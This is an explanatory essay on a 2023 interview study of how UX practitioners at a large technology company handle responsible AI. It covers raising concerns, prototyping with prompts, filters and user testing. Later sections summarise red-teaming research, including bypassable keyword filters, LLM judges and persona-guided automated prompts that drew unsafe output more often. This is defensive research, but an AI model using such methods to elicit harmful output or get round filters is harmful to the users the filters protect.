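# How UX practitioners take on responsible AI work: the 2023 interview study by Wang, Madaio and colleagues

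## What the study asked and how it was done

For *Designing Responsible AI* (2023), Wang, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 15 user experience (UX) practitioners and 8 responsible AI experts at one large technology company. UX practitioners design products or study how people use them. Responsible AI is work to find and reduce the harms an AI system may do to its users and society. This work was the experts' formal job. The main finding is that the UX practitioners were doing it too, although it was not part of their training or official role and their employer did not always recognize it as core to their work.

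The authors group the UX practitioners' work into three practices. Building a responsible AI lens means making a habit of asking about harm at every design decision, and getting colleagues to do the same. Responsible prototyping means looking for possible harms while trying out early versions of a product with a real model. Responsible evaluation means having prospective users help look for harms, with some protection from the model's worst output.

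Qiaosi Wang, Michael Madaio, Shaun Kane, Shivani Kapania, Michael Terry and Lauren Wilcox presented the paper in April 2023 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They do not name the company, but they state that all six of them worked there during the study. It is almost certainly Google, because five of them give Google Research as their affiliation, Wang (of the Georgia Institute of Technology) was an intern at Google Research, and Google Research's publications site lists the paper.

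"UX" covers several jobs. UX researchers interview users and watch them try a product. UX designers and interaction designers plan what the user sees and how the product responds, and UX engineers build working versions of those plans. "Responsible AI" is harder to define. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites one count of 84 sets of AI principles, which mostly agree at a high level but leave it unclear what anyone should do day to day. Wang and colleagues used the term in its general sense and asked participants for their own definitions. Most participants replied by describing what they did, so the paper describes activities rather than defining the term.

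All the UX practitioners had worked on applications that run on very large models, with billions of parameters (numbers adjusted during training). The main example is a large language model, which takes text from a person, called a prompt, and produces text that is likely to come next. The simplest prompt in the paper is "The opposite of hot is", which a model will probably continue with "cold". A prompt can also include few-shot examples, which are sample inputs and outputs that steer the model. The paper's example, "English: Hello. French: Bonjour. English: Goodbye. French:", has no instruction to translate, but its pattern makes a French farewell the likely continuation. A designer can make a rough translation feature by writing this prompt, without training a model or writing code.

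### The gap in earlier research

Researchers had been interviewing people in industry about responsible AI for some years, but mostly the people who build models. Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at 10 companies for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, which they describe as the first systematic study of what commercial teams need to make machine learning fairer. UX titles appear in only two of the seven technology areas they list; the other interviewees were mainly product managers, engineers, data scientists and executives. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 professionals who already had responsible AI projects, and focused on how a company's structure helps or hinders that work.

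Companies used to develop an AI model alongside the product that would use it, but by 2022 many product teams were designing around a large model that another team or company had already trained. Many choices that affect users are then made after the model leaves the research lab, such as what people can type into the product or what the screen leads them to think they are talking to. UX practitioners make or influence many of these choices, but they were not always well placed to do so. *Designerly Understanding* (Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues, 2023), presented at the same 2023 conference, reported that UX designers had trouble understanding pre-trained language models as a material to design with, which limited their ability to decide whether, where and how to use AI.

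Wang and colleagues asked how UX practitioners bring responsible AI considerations into the early design and refinement of AI applications, given the organizations they work in. They also asked what challenges practitioners face when they try to do this.

### Participants and interviews

The team held the interviews in June and July 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so the participants were prompting language models at work before most of the public had tried one. When they worried about how users would understand a chatbot, they were thinking of people with very little experience of language models.

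Recruitment was by snowball sampling inside the company: the researchers emailed contacts and worked outward from there. They looked for UX practitioners who had designed, prototyped or tested applications built on large models, and specifically for those who dealt with responsible AI concerns, whether directly or at the edges of their work. The resulting group had eight UX researchers, four interaction designers, two UX designers and one UX engineer. Most worked on products that handle language. (The demographic figures do not quite add up. The gender counts for the 15 UX practitioners come to 16 and their product areas to 14, though no finding depends on either.)

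The UX practitioners were experienced, averaging 11.8 years in UX, 7.8 years working with AI and 5.6 years at the company. The experts averaged only 2.4 years in responsible AI and 2.3 years at the company, which is consistent with how new the profession was. A new hire might find it much harder to raise an unwelcome concern than someone who has been at the company for five years, but the sample offers little evidence on this.

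The authors interviewed the eight experts for comparison. Four were responsible AI researchers, two were ethics advisors and two were ethics specialists or reviewers, and their backgrounds ranged from machine learning to philosophy and law. The experts reviewed or advised on other teams' projects. The authors asked how they did this to see which parts of the UX practitioners' unofficial work resembled the experts' official jobs.

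Most sessions were video calls of about an hour. The interviewers asked each UX practitioner to walk through one or two real projects, including how responsible AI issues had come up, whether they changed the project's direction, and what the practitioner did about them. They asked the experts similar questions about a project those experts had advised on, and asked both groups what would improve the process. Asking about particular projects was sensible because people asked about their principles in the abstract tend to give the answers they would like to be true.

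The interviewers also described PromptMaker, an internal web tool for writing and testing prompts, to every participant to get them talking about how such tools were changing their work. Seven of the UX practitioners already used it in their jobs. Jiang, Olson and colleagues (2022) explain how the tool works in their paper *PromptMaker*. The user types a prompt freely or fills in rows of examples that the tool joins into a single few-shot prompt. The user then enters a test input and reads several of the model's outputs. A slider controls how random those outputs are. Once a prompt works well enough, a prototype can call it over the network, so a mock-up of a translation app, for example, can produce real translations.

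In 2021, Jiang and colleagues studied prototyping with prompts among eleven people at their own institution. Eight of them, mostly designers, used PromptMaker during a three-week sprint. The other three, front-end engineers who had been prototyping with prompts for several months, joined a one-hour workshop about that work. One participant guessed that prompting made prototyping four times as fast. Jiang and colleagues also warned that success on a few example inputs may not carry over to real settings, which limits what such a prototype can reveal about responsible AI. Michael Terry is an author of both papers, so participants in the 2023 study were discussing a tool that one of the researchers had helped develop, though they still criticized it.

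### From transcripts to three practices

Wang, Madaio and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis, a method devised by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, to identify three practices from 23 interviews. A researcher using this method reads the material closely, attaches short labels, called codes, to passages and builds the codes into larger patterns, called themes. Braun and Clarke explain in *One size fits all?* that a code captures a single observation, while a theme joins many observations under one central idea. If an interviewee mentions a launch date that left no time for testing, "launch pressure" could be a code. A theme would have to connect that remark with others, perhaps under the idea that concerns reach a team too late to change anything.

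Braun and Clarke describe six phases: getting to know the data, coding it, generating first themes, reviewing them, defining and naming them, and writing up. Five of the six authors did the analysis. They all read the transcripts and took notes, then divided the transcripts so that at least two people coded each one. Each person coded nine to eleven transcripts and wrote hundreds of codes. Over repeated meetings, they arrived at 53 preliminary themes and four broad categories, including challenges and strategies. After more discussion, they reduced these to the three practices, each with two themes.

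Many teams that code interviews also calculate an inter-rater score, a measure of how often two people gave the same passage the same label. Wang and colleagues did not, and this was deliberate. Braun and Clarke consider such scores meaningless in reflexive analysis. A score treats the researcher's own viewpoint as an error to keep under control, whereas they treat it as something the researcher uses to make sense of the data. So the fact that two people coded each transcript is no reliability check, and by the method's own logic it did not need to be one. (Wang and colleagues call the approach "post-positivist", which is a loose label for a method whose inventors define it against positivist coding.)

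The drawback is that another team might have divided the same interviews differently. Wang, Madaio and colleagues also give few counts. They mostly write that "many" or "several" practitioners did something, so readers have to judge from the quotations. Braun and Clarke complain that researchers often summarize everything people said on a subject and call it a theme, with no shared idea holding it together. By that standard, some of the study's results arguably look more like topics than themes. The responsible AI lens does have a shared idea, but "responsible prototyping" seems closer to a stage of the work under which the team grouped several different things. The categories are therefore convenient for describing practitioners' daily work but weaker as a theory of it.

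### How far the evidence reaches

Wang and colleagues sought out UX practitioners who already dealt with responsible AI, so their interviews can show that the work exists and how people go about it, but not how common it is, at this company or anywhere else. Holstein and colleagues had the same problem and followed their interviews with an anonymous survey of 267 practitioners to see how widely the themes held. That survey also spread from contact to contact, so its respondents may not have been representative, but it did give them proportions, which Wang and colleagues don't have.

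Twenty-three participants is typical for this field. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners and found that the interview studies averaged 27 people. Researchers also commonly select people who already do the work. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), for example, drew on interviews with 17 practitioners from various roles who had all worked on fairness.

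A more serious weakness, I think most readers would agree, is

 that everything rests on what people told their own colleagues. Someone who describes their conscientiousness to a coworker who studies the subject has reason to be generous. When a participant credits an activity with changing a team's mind, no engineer or manager from that team is there to confirm it. The researchers did sit in on a design sprint, a few days in which a group goes from first ideas to a tested prototype, but they chose not to use their observations as data. They recruited four of its participants for interviews instead. Two of the authors also read documents that participants supplied, such as sprint materials and findings from user studies, which provides a partial check.

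Before submitting the paper, the researchers emailed participants their interpretations and the quotations they planned to use, and asked for comments. This catches mistakes, but it also lets employees soften remarks about their employers, which tends to make the picture more flattering. The complaints in the paper about the rush to ship products and about work that earned no credit therefore deserve somewhat more trust than the success stories.

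As insiders, Wang and colleagues also had access that outsiders struggle to get. When Holstein and colleagues approached people at other companies, many declined because they feared that their team's name would leak to the press, worried about giving away trade secrets, or distrusted researchers in general. Wang and colleagues could discuss projects in detail because they and their interviewees worked for the same company and could keep its secrets. Only about a fifth of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review have an author from industry. However, readers cannot check the confidential details behind the quotations.

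Wang, Madaio and colleagues name three limits. All participants came from one company, whose culture and processes may have shaped what they did, although almost all had worked at other technology companies and the interviewers invited them to draw on that experience. Most talked about language and vision models, so work on sound, for example, might raise different problems. The products all followed what the authors call a model-first path, in which the model exists before anyone designs a product around it. The authors ask for replications at companies of other sizes and with other ways of developing AI.

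The model-first limit has become less restrictive since 2022. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, four of them designers, who build products by prompting existing models. They worked in healthcare, law, education and other sectors, at organizations from startups to Fortune 500 companies. Research on responsible AI has been slower to change. Deng and colleagues found that most studies up to August 2025 still dealt with predictive or traditional machine learning and did not focus specifically on generative models.

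## Raising concerns inside a product team

One UX practitioner told Wang and colleagues that problems might not come to light unless somebody looked for them, and called this way of looking a lens. The researchers used the word to name the first of their three practices, the responsible AI lens. A single review before launch might catch a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but by then it is late to ask whether people should get health advice from a chatbot at all. A designer with a responsible AI lens would ask that while the team was still choosing which problem to solve. Designers also examine their own social position and the company's, since both affect what they build.

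### Learning what to look for

Most of the guidance that UX practitioners used came from the company's responsible AI experts, who ran reviews, office hours and workshops and wrote frameworks for other teams. (Wang and colleagues label the experts R1 to R8 and the UX practitioners U1 to U15.) R6, R8 and their colleagues were writing an AI harms framework, which set out the concerns specific to each domain along with recommended practices. R8 found it useful as a memory aid, because even someone who did this work all the time could forget a possible harm. Product teams, who were new to the subject, liked it because they could quickly see the range of things that could go wrong.

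UX practitioners looked for internal documents on responsible AI and read outside literature. They then had to adapt general advice to a particular product, which Wang and colleagues call translation. For example, the colleagues of one participant, U14, turned a general concern about fairness into a fixed procedure for collecting data that became part of the team's routine. A few practitioners found nothing that fit their field, so they wrote frameworks from scratch.

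None of the participants mentioned value-sensitive design, probably the best-known academic method for building human values into technology. *It is currently hodgepodge* (Varanasi and Goyal, 2023) repeats the criticism that the method is slow and often needs specialists, which may explain why no one mentioned it.

Once practitioners knew what to look for, they tried to raise responsible AI with colleagues early. Wang and colleagues call these opening activities "responsibility lifts". U4 described a design sprint on products powered by language models, where participants had written instructions to consider the responsibility implications of each idea. U14 organized the conversational AI sprint that the researchers observed, and invited speakers from the company to open it with a short talk on responsible AI. He wanted designers, prototypers and engineers to keep the subject in mind later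 in their work.

A talk like this takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to give up a favorite idea. But U14 claimed only that it kept the subject "at least top of mind", and he gave no example of a design that changed as a result. A responsibility lift also works only if the person who cares about harm is there at the beginning, and often that person was not.

### Late arrivals with little authority

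Many of the experts and UX practitioners worked on central teams that served many products. They described "dropping in" to a project for one phase and then leaving. They usually arrived early in the project, but the team had already made decisions that were hard to reverse. The newcomers also had to work out who held power in the group and explain the basics of responsible AI again. This arrangement fits badly with the idea of a lens, because the person asking about harm soon leaves.

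The company's culture also made it harder to raise concerns. Participants said it rewarded moving fast and talking about the good an AI system would do. Even experts struggled with this, although some could block a release. They worked mostly with teams that had asked for help. R3 said that experts could try to impose changes, but that the interest had to come from the team. That is sensible advice about changing people's minds, but the teams that most needed a review were presumably less likely to ask for one.

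UX practitioners had less power to change a project's direction. They shared the team's deadlines, so any delay they caused also delayed their own work. They worried that colleagues would see them as a "blocker", someone who stops things from shipping. A designer who relies on engineers for help has good reason to soften objections. Working with the team every day did have an advantage, since a designer can question a decision while the team is still making it.

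These tensions arose at more than one company. Varanasi and Goyal interviewed 23 practitioners at 10 organizations between April and June 2022, finishing just as Wang and colleagues began. Only three of the 23 were UX designers or researchers, and the rest included engineers, product managers and policy staff. Some of their employers had set up central teams to advise on responsible AI. A manager who ran such a program at a large technology company, and whose word "hodgepodge" appears in the paper's title, said that some teams arrived with a list of possible harms, while others came because somebody had told them to. Others had been told to find help but did not know that the program existed.

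Lateness was also a problem in Varanasi and Goyal's study, where three participants described concerns that first came up during implementation. One engineer explained that a fairness complaint often meant going back to the data and rebuilding the model. These concerns came late even if the person who raised them had been on the team all along, so giving every team a permanent responsible AI specialist would solve only part of the problem.

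Varanasi and Goyal also described "vigilantes", a term they borrowed from a participant for people who took on responsible AI work without being asked. Five participants said that leading such efforts put a strain on their working lives, and two had seen the strain lead people to give up the work. Some practitioners had no chance to raise ethical questions before management settled them. One engineer said that people higher up had cleared the ethics of a project and chosen the values to implement before the engineer received it.

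The evidence so far comes from interviews, but for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one organization in 2023. Its governance team had written templates and training modules, yet responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings the governance team was invited to. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if her employer made her. Another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. These findings suggest that the UX practitioners' worries about an indifferent audience were realistic.

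### Blameless warnings and fake headlines

U8 had learned to make a warning "as blameless as possible". He told the team that something could go wrong, then explained how it could affect people and the business. He strongly recommended that the team act, but added, "You can choose to act on that or not". Because he accused nobody, the team had no need to defend itself. Naming the harm to the business also gave a manager a reason to act that they could repeat to superiors. U8 gave up little by leaving the decision to the team, since he probably could not have forced the matter anyway, but this approach also lets a team listen politely and carry on as before.

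In Varanasi and Goyal's study, the facilitator of a company program used a similar tactic. The facilitator wrote objections that a team needed to hear in the voice of the team's own members, so that the criticism did not seem to come from outsiders.

When the team was not responding to concerns about a product idea, U12 made a slide deck of fake newspaper headlines about how the idea could go wrong. The team took the idea no further, and U12 thought the deck had "a big effect".

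This is the clearest success in the paper's account of raising concerns. A UX practitioner without the power to veto an idea was able to make the case against it with an afternoon's work and a few slides, and the team dropped it. The headlines may not have been the reason, since teams often abandon ideas because of cost or because a manager loses interest. Nobody knows how many similar decks had no effect.

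It is unclear whether the team was right to drop the idea, because a vivid headline can make an unlikely harm feel probable. A UX researcher in Varanasi and Goyal's study had a similar worry about showing colleagues painful clips of users. The researcher considered this influence if the clip was representative and manipulation if it was not. This test is hard to apply to a fake headline because the event has not happened.

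An experiment by Nahar and colleagues provides better evidence that invented stories can get a team's attention. They used a language model to write "sticky stories", short accounts of harm that a practitioner's own system might cause. In one, software that schedules elevator repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible elevator and keeps postponing its maintenance, until a disabled employee is trapped for hours. The researchers wanted each story to be concrete, severe and surprising because they believed practitioners had grown numb to real headlines about biased hiring tools and self-driving car crashes, which seemed unrelated to their own work.

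Nahar and colleagues tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI. Those who read sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read plainer ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. So U12's headlines may well have worked because they were about the team's own product. But the researchers measured attention and the harms people listed, not whether anyone later changed or cancelled a product.

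Raising a concern well can also achieve very little. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Richmond Wong (2025) recalls meeting Francine, a UX professional at a large enterprise software company, in 2018. She and her coworkers had learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families at international borders and wanted help with its software. Francine and a colleague drafted a letter of objection. Her immediate manager seemed supportive, but a senior executive basically told them to do their jobs. The company then hired an outside contractor to help the client, so Francine did not have to do the work, but the harm she had objected to continued.

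Francine's case was not about AI. She wanted a company to turn away a paying customer, whereas U12 wanted a team to give up an idea. Such arguments are probably much easier to win while there is still little to lose. Either way, somebody else makes the decision. A practitioner interviewed for *Privy* (2025), a study of a tool for finding privacy risks in AI product ideas, said that employees can point out a risk, but leadership can "still push the feature out".

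### The case against business arguments

When U8 mentioned harm to the business, he used a tactic that Wong had described in *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* (2021). Wong interviewed UX professionals at large American technology companies and observed their meetups. These professionals were trying to change their employers as well as their products, by making room for UX expertise on values, making values visible to colleagues and changing how the organization worked. In Wang and colleagues' summary, a practitioner might widen the definition of a "user", tie a concern to the targets the company uses to judge its teams, or make a business case. Wong called this resistance "soft" because it relies on the industry's own way of thinking.

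The objection to these business arguments is that they accept the priorities they are supposed to change. If a team should prevent a harm because it would be expensive, then the team has no reason to prevent harms that cost the company nothing, such as harms to people who are not customers and whose complaints never reach a newspaper. According to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), companies across the industry have already absorbed ethics into their business strategy, which lets them look ethical without changing much.

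The 2026 literature review by Deng and colleagues offers some support for the objection. Many practitioners in the studies they reviewed said that appeals to customer trust, reputation and legal risk were among their main ways of persuading leadership. Many also said that arguments from profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. This is the practitioners' own judgment, however, and nobody had compared similar teams that heard different arguments. A team that wants a business case before it will discuss harm might have done the minimum whatever argument it heard.

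Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, give an example of how a business argument can succeed without achieving its purpose. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who build, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. One worked on software that rates companies' supply chains by risk, and said that most companies did not care about the issue until investors pressed them. Another participant pointed out that a company can reduce its own risk simply by avoiding dangerous suppliers, which leaves the workers no better off.

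For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Even these specialists had little authority over products, and they made progress mostly by presenting ethics as a response to regulation or as a form of quality control. The title refers to the result, a narrow kind of ethics that has trouble with any concern outside those two categories. But people without formal power have few other ways to persuade a team, and a UX designer is unlikely to manage without arguments that specialists need.

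In Varanasi and Goyal's study, teams tended to put aside values that had no business case or could not easily be measured. One team building a model for automated street lighting wanted to prioritize high-crime areas for safety. The client replied that people there would only vandalize the lights again and create a repair backlog, and the team gave up on the issue.

The reply is a convincing defense of U8, who talked about harm to people as well as harm to the business. Wong also thinks that soft tactics can still bring about change. But the reply is much less convincing as a defense of a company that leaves responsible AI to such persuasion, because preventing some serious harms will never have a good business case.

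Obstacles other than profit also get in the way. Many of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees were strongly committed to fighting exploitation, and several worked for research or civil society organizations, but they still could not always act on the concerns they recognized. One research team had time to talk to workers and think through its design, and decided not to collect photographs of them even though frontline staff wanted the feature. A researcher at an international organization could refuse to share victims' data with law enforcement because protecting victims was part of the unit's mandate. A developer building a tool to assess the risk of forced labor at sea concluded that doing it responsibly would mean spending time with its intended users, but the developer's fellowship provided no money, contacts or mandate for that. The prototype remained unfinished, and the developer lost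 motivation.

These were small projects in an unusual field, and the researchers relied on participants' own accounts. But the developer at the end of that list had already accepted the concern. Blameless framing and fake headlines can help a team notice a harm and take it seriously, but they don't give anyone the time or authority to fix it.

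## Prototyping and user testing when the model may produce harmful output

UX practitioners could rarely stop a project, but they had more control over what appeared on the screen and how the team tested it. They worried about much the same harms as the experts in Wang and colleagues' study, including misinformation, stereotyping, loss of privacy and overreliance on AI. The experts looked for these harms mainly by asking teams about worst cases and by adversarial testing, which means deliberately writing inputs that may produce harmful output. The UX practitioners tended to start with the user and what that user would think the product was.

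### What users believe about the system

A mental model is a user's idea of what a system is and how it works. It is hard to form an accurate mental model of a language model because its output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Practitioners worried that users would overestimate the language model or treat it as human.

U10, a UX researcher, asked people how they thought a system worked. Some said there was "a person that's looking at these" who answered very quickly. She wasn't sure whether the team had a duty to correct them, or what harm might follow if it didn't. She also described prototyping a tool for people with health conditions. Someone using such a tool might see less reason to visit a nurse if they believed one had already read their question.

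U1 complained that people think of a language model as a general-purpose chatbot first and only later discover its other uses. Some teams therefore built applications that were not chatbots. Others limited what users could type and what the model could answer, for example by blocking off-topic questions. U14 wanted to show users which features were available, because he thought trust came from knowing what the system could do. Tight limits keep users from expecting too much, but they also hide how the model fails. A list of features may make the system seem more dependable than it is.

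U7's team found that a prototype looked like a finished product, which led users to expect better conversation than the model could manage. The team replaced the design with what U7 called an "old-school Lo-Fi terminal chatbot", a plain text window like those on early computers. A plain design is an easy and honest way to lower expectations during a test. It is less useful at launch, when the company wants the product to look finished, and the team then has to find out again what people expect of it.

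Wang and colleagues mention research on "folk theories", the explanations ordinary people invent for how algorithms work. This research suggests that designers may learn more from what a theory reveals about a person's attitude to the system than from checking whether the theory is correct. That seems reasonable for a music recommender but not for U10's users, who were wrong about whether a human was involved. A better suggestion from the same discussion is "seamful" design, which deliberately shows people where a system's abilities end.

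U10's problem was partly specific to 2022, since far fewer people would now mistake the software for a fast typist. But people who know they are talking to software can still treat it as a person. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that children and teenagers increasingly use chatbots as friends and even romantic partners.

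### Test-driving the model

Designers have long tested ideas before anyone builds them, for example through Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person types the machine's replies. This works well for learning whether people want a feature, but the hidden person will not insult a participant or invent a medical fact, so the study misses the harms that come from the model itself.

Testing a real model on toy examples, made-up inputs meant to resemble real use, solves only part of the problem. U3 pointed out that participants in a short, supervised session do not bring their own data and needs. U10 said someone with a health condition might be far more anxious, and far more determined to find information, than anyone in a study, so her team was left guessing, or "reading the tea leaves". Longer studies in people's normal surroundings would help, but pressure to ship quickly made them hard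 to arrange.

Practitioners tried many prompts directly on the model, often through PromptMaker, to learn what it could and could not do. Many called this "test-driving". They wanted to decide whether a design idea suited the model and to find problems before users did.

This was hard to turn into a repeatable method. U5 loved PromptMaker but called prompting a "weird art form", because a single space at the end of a prompt could change the whole output. This is probably because language models read text in chunks called tokens, which often include the space before a word. A prompt that already ends in a space breaks the usual pattern, so the model may continue in an odd way. A designer who doesn't know this sees two seemingly identical prompts produce different results.

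Small changes to a prompt can still affect how well newer models perform. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character separating the examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on GPT-4o, using a common multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model scored 79 percent with "@" and 33 percent with "?". The average was 69 percent, so most characters did far better than the worst one, but designers have no obvious way to tell which to avoid. Among the study's openly available models, a large version of Llama was no less sensitive to the choice of character than a small one.

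Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have exaggerated how sensitive models are to the wording of prompts. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring, which often marked correct answers wrong because the model had phrased them differently. A designer who reads the outputs would recognize those answers as correct.

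However, Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found a good deal of variation across four models. On average, 54 percent of the variability on individual examples came from how particular phrasings combined with particular examples, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example. A prompt that works on the five inputs a designer tries may therefore fail on a sixth. Benchmark scores also leave out much of what a designer looking for harm needs to know, since a model can give the right answer in an insulting way.

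### Whose beliefs go into the prompt

U3 was more worried about what prompts contained than about their instability. Whoever writes a prompt chooses its wording and examples, and so may be "codifying our own belief systems". New users with different beliefs then get answers that reflect the prompt writer's.

Subramonyam, Dieber and colleagues (2024) observed this in 13 workshops, described in *Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications* (later retitled *Prototyping with Prompts*). They ran the workshops in the United States and India between June and August 2023 with 39 people, none of whom had built a generative AI application before. In each workshop, a UX professional, an engineer and a product manager spent about an hour prototyping a tool that would write Instagram marketing posts.

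In four of the sessions, the team's prompts led the model to reinforce stereotypes. One product manager assumed that the audience for a Tesla advertisement was mostly men of about 35. A UX participant imagined advertising skin cleanser to men by showing someone covered in mud after a hard day's work, and doubted that this would suit women. Marketing depends on such guesses, and some may be accurate, but Subramonyam and colleagues point out that people who use the finished tool can't see the guesses in its prompts. For example, a marketer who selects "exciting" from a menu doesn't know what the team decided that exciting means for a woman of 60.

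Teams also fitted their prompts too closely to the examples they had, which the researchers call overfitting. The researchers contributed to this in the first five sessions by supplying a detailed example about a beauty product, and most participants designed a tool for that product instead of a general one. Later groups received more varied examples, including posts from a clothing brand, and did better. A few well-chosen examples can therefore narrow designers' thinking as well as the model's output.

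The workshops also suggest that surprising output was not always the model's fault. One product manager asked for at least 100 characters, got 174, and complained that the model had ignored the instruction. The output met his request as worded, though he probably meant something else.

U3's remedy for biased prompts was to collect few-shot examples from many people and discard those that looked too similar. He wanted the examples to cover the range of inputs a product might receive, including some slightly adversarial ones. This is probably the best idea in the interviews for making a prompt depend less on one person's perspective, and it takes little effort. But contributors may have much in common, especially if they are all colleagues, and U3 still decided which examples counted as different. Wang and colleagues add that contributors may write for the model in general, without knowing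 who will use the product or where. Most of the other practitioners had no standard way to handle the problem and hoped that varied examples or later user tests would catch it.

### Filters, narrowed scope and blocklists

Practitioners wanted to involve users early, but they had often seen the models produce toxic text. U8 asked himself what he could do "before this gets to someone who's not on the team". U15's team tried to detect offensive user input and model output, and also limited what people could enter and what the model could produce. U1's team added filters to keep the output on topic and inoffensive, along with a blocklist of words or phrases that the product refuses to accept or show.

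A blocklist can block harmless outputs and miss harmful ones. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful. A blocklist stops 60 outputs, but 45 of those are harmless and are blocked because they name an identity group. It stops 15 of the harmful outputs and misses the other 5 because they contain no listed word.

This invented list catches 75 percent of the harmful outputs and blocks fewer than 5 percent of the harmless ones, which is good by some measures. But harmful outputs are so rare that the list still blocks more harmless outputs than harmful ones. All 45 of the harmless outputs it blocks concern the same group of people, who may find that the product will hardly discuss them. Wang and colleagues call this a harm of erasure. It happens because the list blocks words regardless of who is using them or why.

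R1 objected to "always taking the sledgehammer and just suppressing results" and wanted developers to teach the model to respond more appropriately, so that users could still raise difficult subjects. R8 replied, in effect, that product teams had this problem but couldn't fix the model themselves. Some products run on several models at once, and a product team "can't go back and retrain the model". The most it could do was add a blocklist to the product's own code.

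R8 was right about the choice a product team faced in 2022, and a crude filter is better than none when a user test is two days away. But the company may have had a better choice, because somebody there could presumably retrain the model. R1's objection applies to whoever could do that.

In the 2023 workshops, participants wrote limits into their prompts, for instance by telling the model to avoid harmful language. This doesn't require retraining, but it may not work every time. Narrowing the task also has a drawback, and one engineer who thought that removing the choice of tone might be good for safety wondered whether it would mean a "loss of creativity". Product teams have had more options since then because newer models are much better at following written instructions.

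Filters have also changed. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets for red-teaming (adversarial testing). One of them described keyword matching as easy to bypass and prone to both false positives and false negatives. He and many others now used a language model to judge whether an output was harmful. The model can consider context, but he found that it might score the same prompt differently each time. Switching from a blocklist to a model therefore reduces crude mistakes but makes the remaining ones harder to predict.

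### Running the test

Once the prototype was safe enough to show, practitioners had to decide what to look for in user tests. U7 thought a test limited to buttons and font sizes would miss what mattered. Participants in these sessions both gave opinions on the product and helped find out how its model could fail.

There was never time to examine everything. U15 advised a team with 21 items to start with the five that nobody had tested, because the team knew least about them. This is a good rule for learning quickly, but a team that follows it should also check that none of the other 16 is known to be dangerous.

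Practitioners tried to recruit people of different ages, races, genders and levels of technical skill. At the start of a session, U3 told participants that the technology was at an early stage, that they might see something harmful, and that he wanted them to talk to him about it. He admitted to some anxiety because he and the participant were both seeing each output for the first time. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked 11 industry practitioners to try out a red-teaming tool and told them they could pause or stop at any time, a safeguard any team could easily copy.

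Even after a warning, participants in user studies often say what they think the researcher wants to hear and avoid embarrassing subjects. U13's team tried to match moderators and participants by race or ethnicity, because people may not feel comfortable discussing unfairness with someone who has never experienced it. The reasoning is plausible, but nobody in the study compared matched and unmatched sessions. Two people of the same race may also differ in class, age or religion, and a team can only match moderators to participants if its own staff is diverse enough.

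Sometimes the preparation was not enough. In one design sprint, U14 had about two and a half days before outsiders tried the prototypes. If the model produced something terrible, the team could only "make the screen go blank" and hope the participant had not read it. A colleague could have checked each reply before it appeared, but that would have slowed the prototype. Postponing the test would probably have been better, but a sprint does not allow that.

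Current models are much less likely than earlier models to respond abusively to an innocent question, so a team today would seldom need to use the blank screen. The remaining harms are harder to spot in a single session because many depend on who is asking and what happens over a long conversation.

### Context and viewpoint in red-teaming

Specialists in red-teaming have not solved this either. Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 tested only single exchanges, a prompt and one reply. All had a computer science background, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside that field. They mostly tried to cover as many prompts as possible and seldom asked who would be at risk. (Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so company teams may do better.)

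Several participants found that harm depends on context. One was unsure whether to count a prompt about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he was working. Another asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would affect his eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese answer was that he shouldn't worry and should keep using his phone. It would be hard to write a general list of harms that covered both cases.

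A user test has advantages here because the team knows what the product is for and roughly who will use it, and participants can hold a whole conversation. But a test with a dozen people covers very little, and recruiting is slow.

Deng, Jha and colleagues tried to get some of the variety of human testers without recruiting people. They used personas, short descriptions of imagined individuals, to guide a language model as it wrote test prompts. Without personas, an existing automated method drew unsafe output in about 15 percent of attempts, averaged over six models. Automatically generated personas of red-teaming experts raised this to 22 percent, but those of ordinary users raised it only to 16 percent. The ordinary-user personas produced the most varied prompts, but the study measured variety by counting repeated words, which does not measure differences in viewpoint. (Lauren Wilcox is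 an author of both this study and the 2023 one.)

One of the 11 practitioners pointed out that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than its members speaking. The researchers agree that personas cannot replace lived experience, and recommend that people from the community review or help write them when the stakes are high. Personas may be useful for a first pass before a user test, but a team that used them to avoid recruiting anyone would again be testing its own assumptions.

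### Finding faults without a say

Real participants can describe their own experience, but this does not give them influence over the product. Wang and colleagues warn that a company may simply extract information from the people it invites. Participants look at offensive output, or have to provoke it themselves, and the team, which has already decided what to build, takes away a list of faults.

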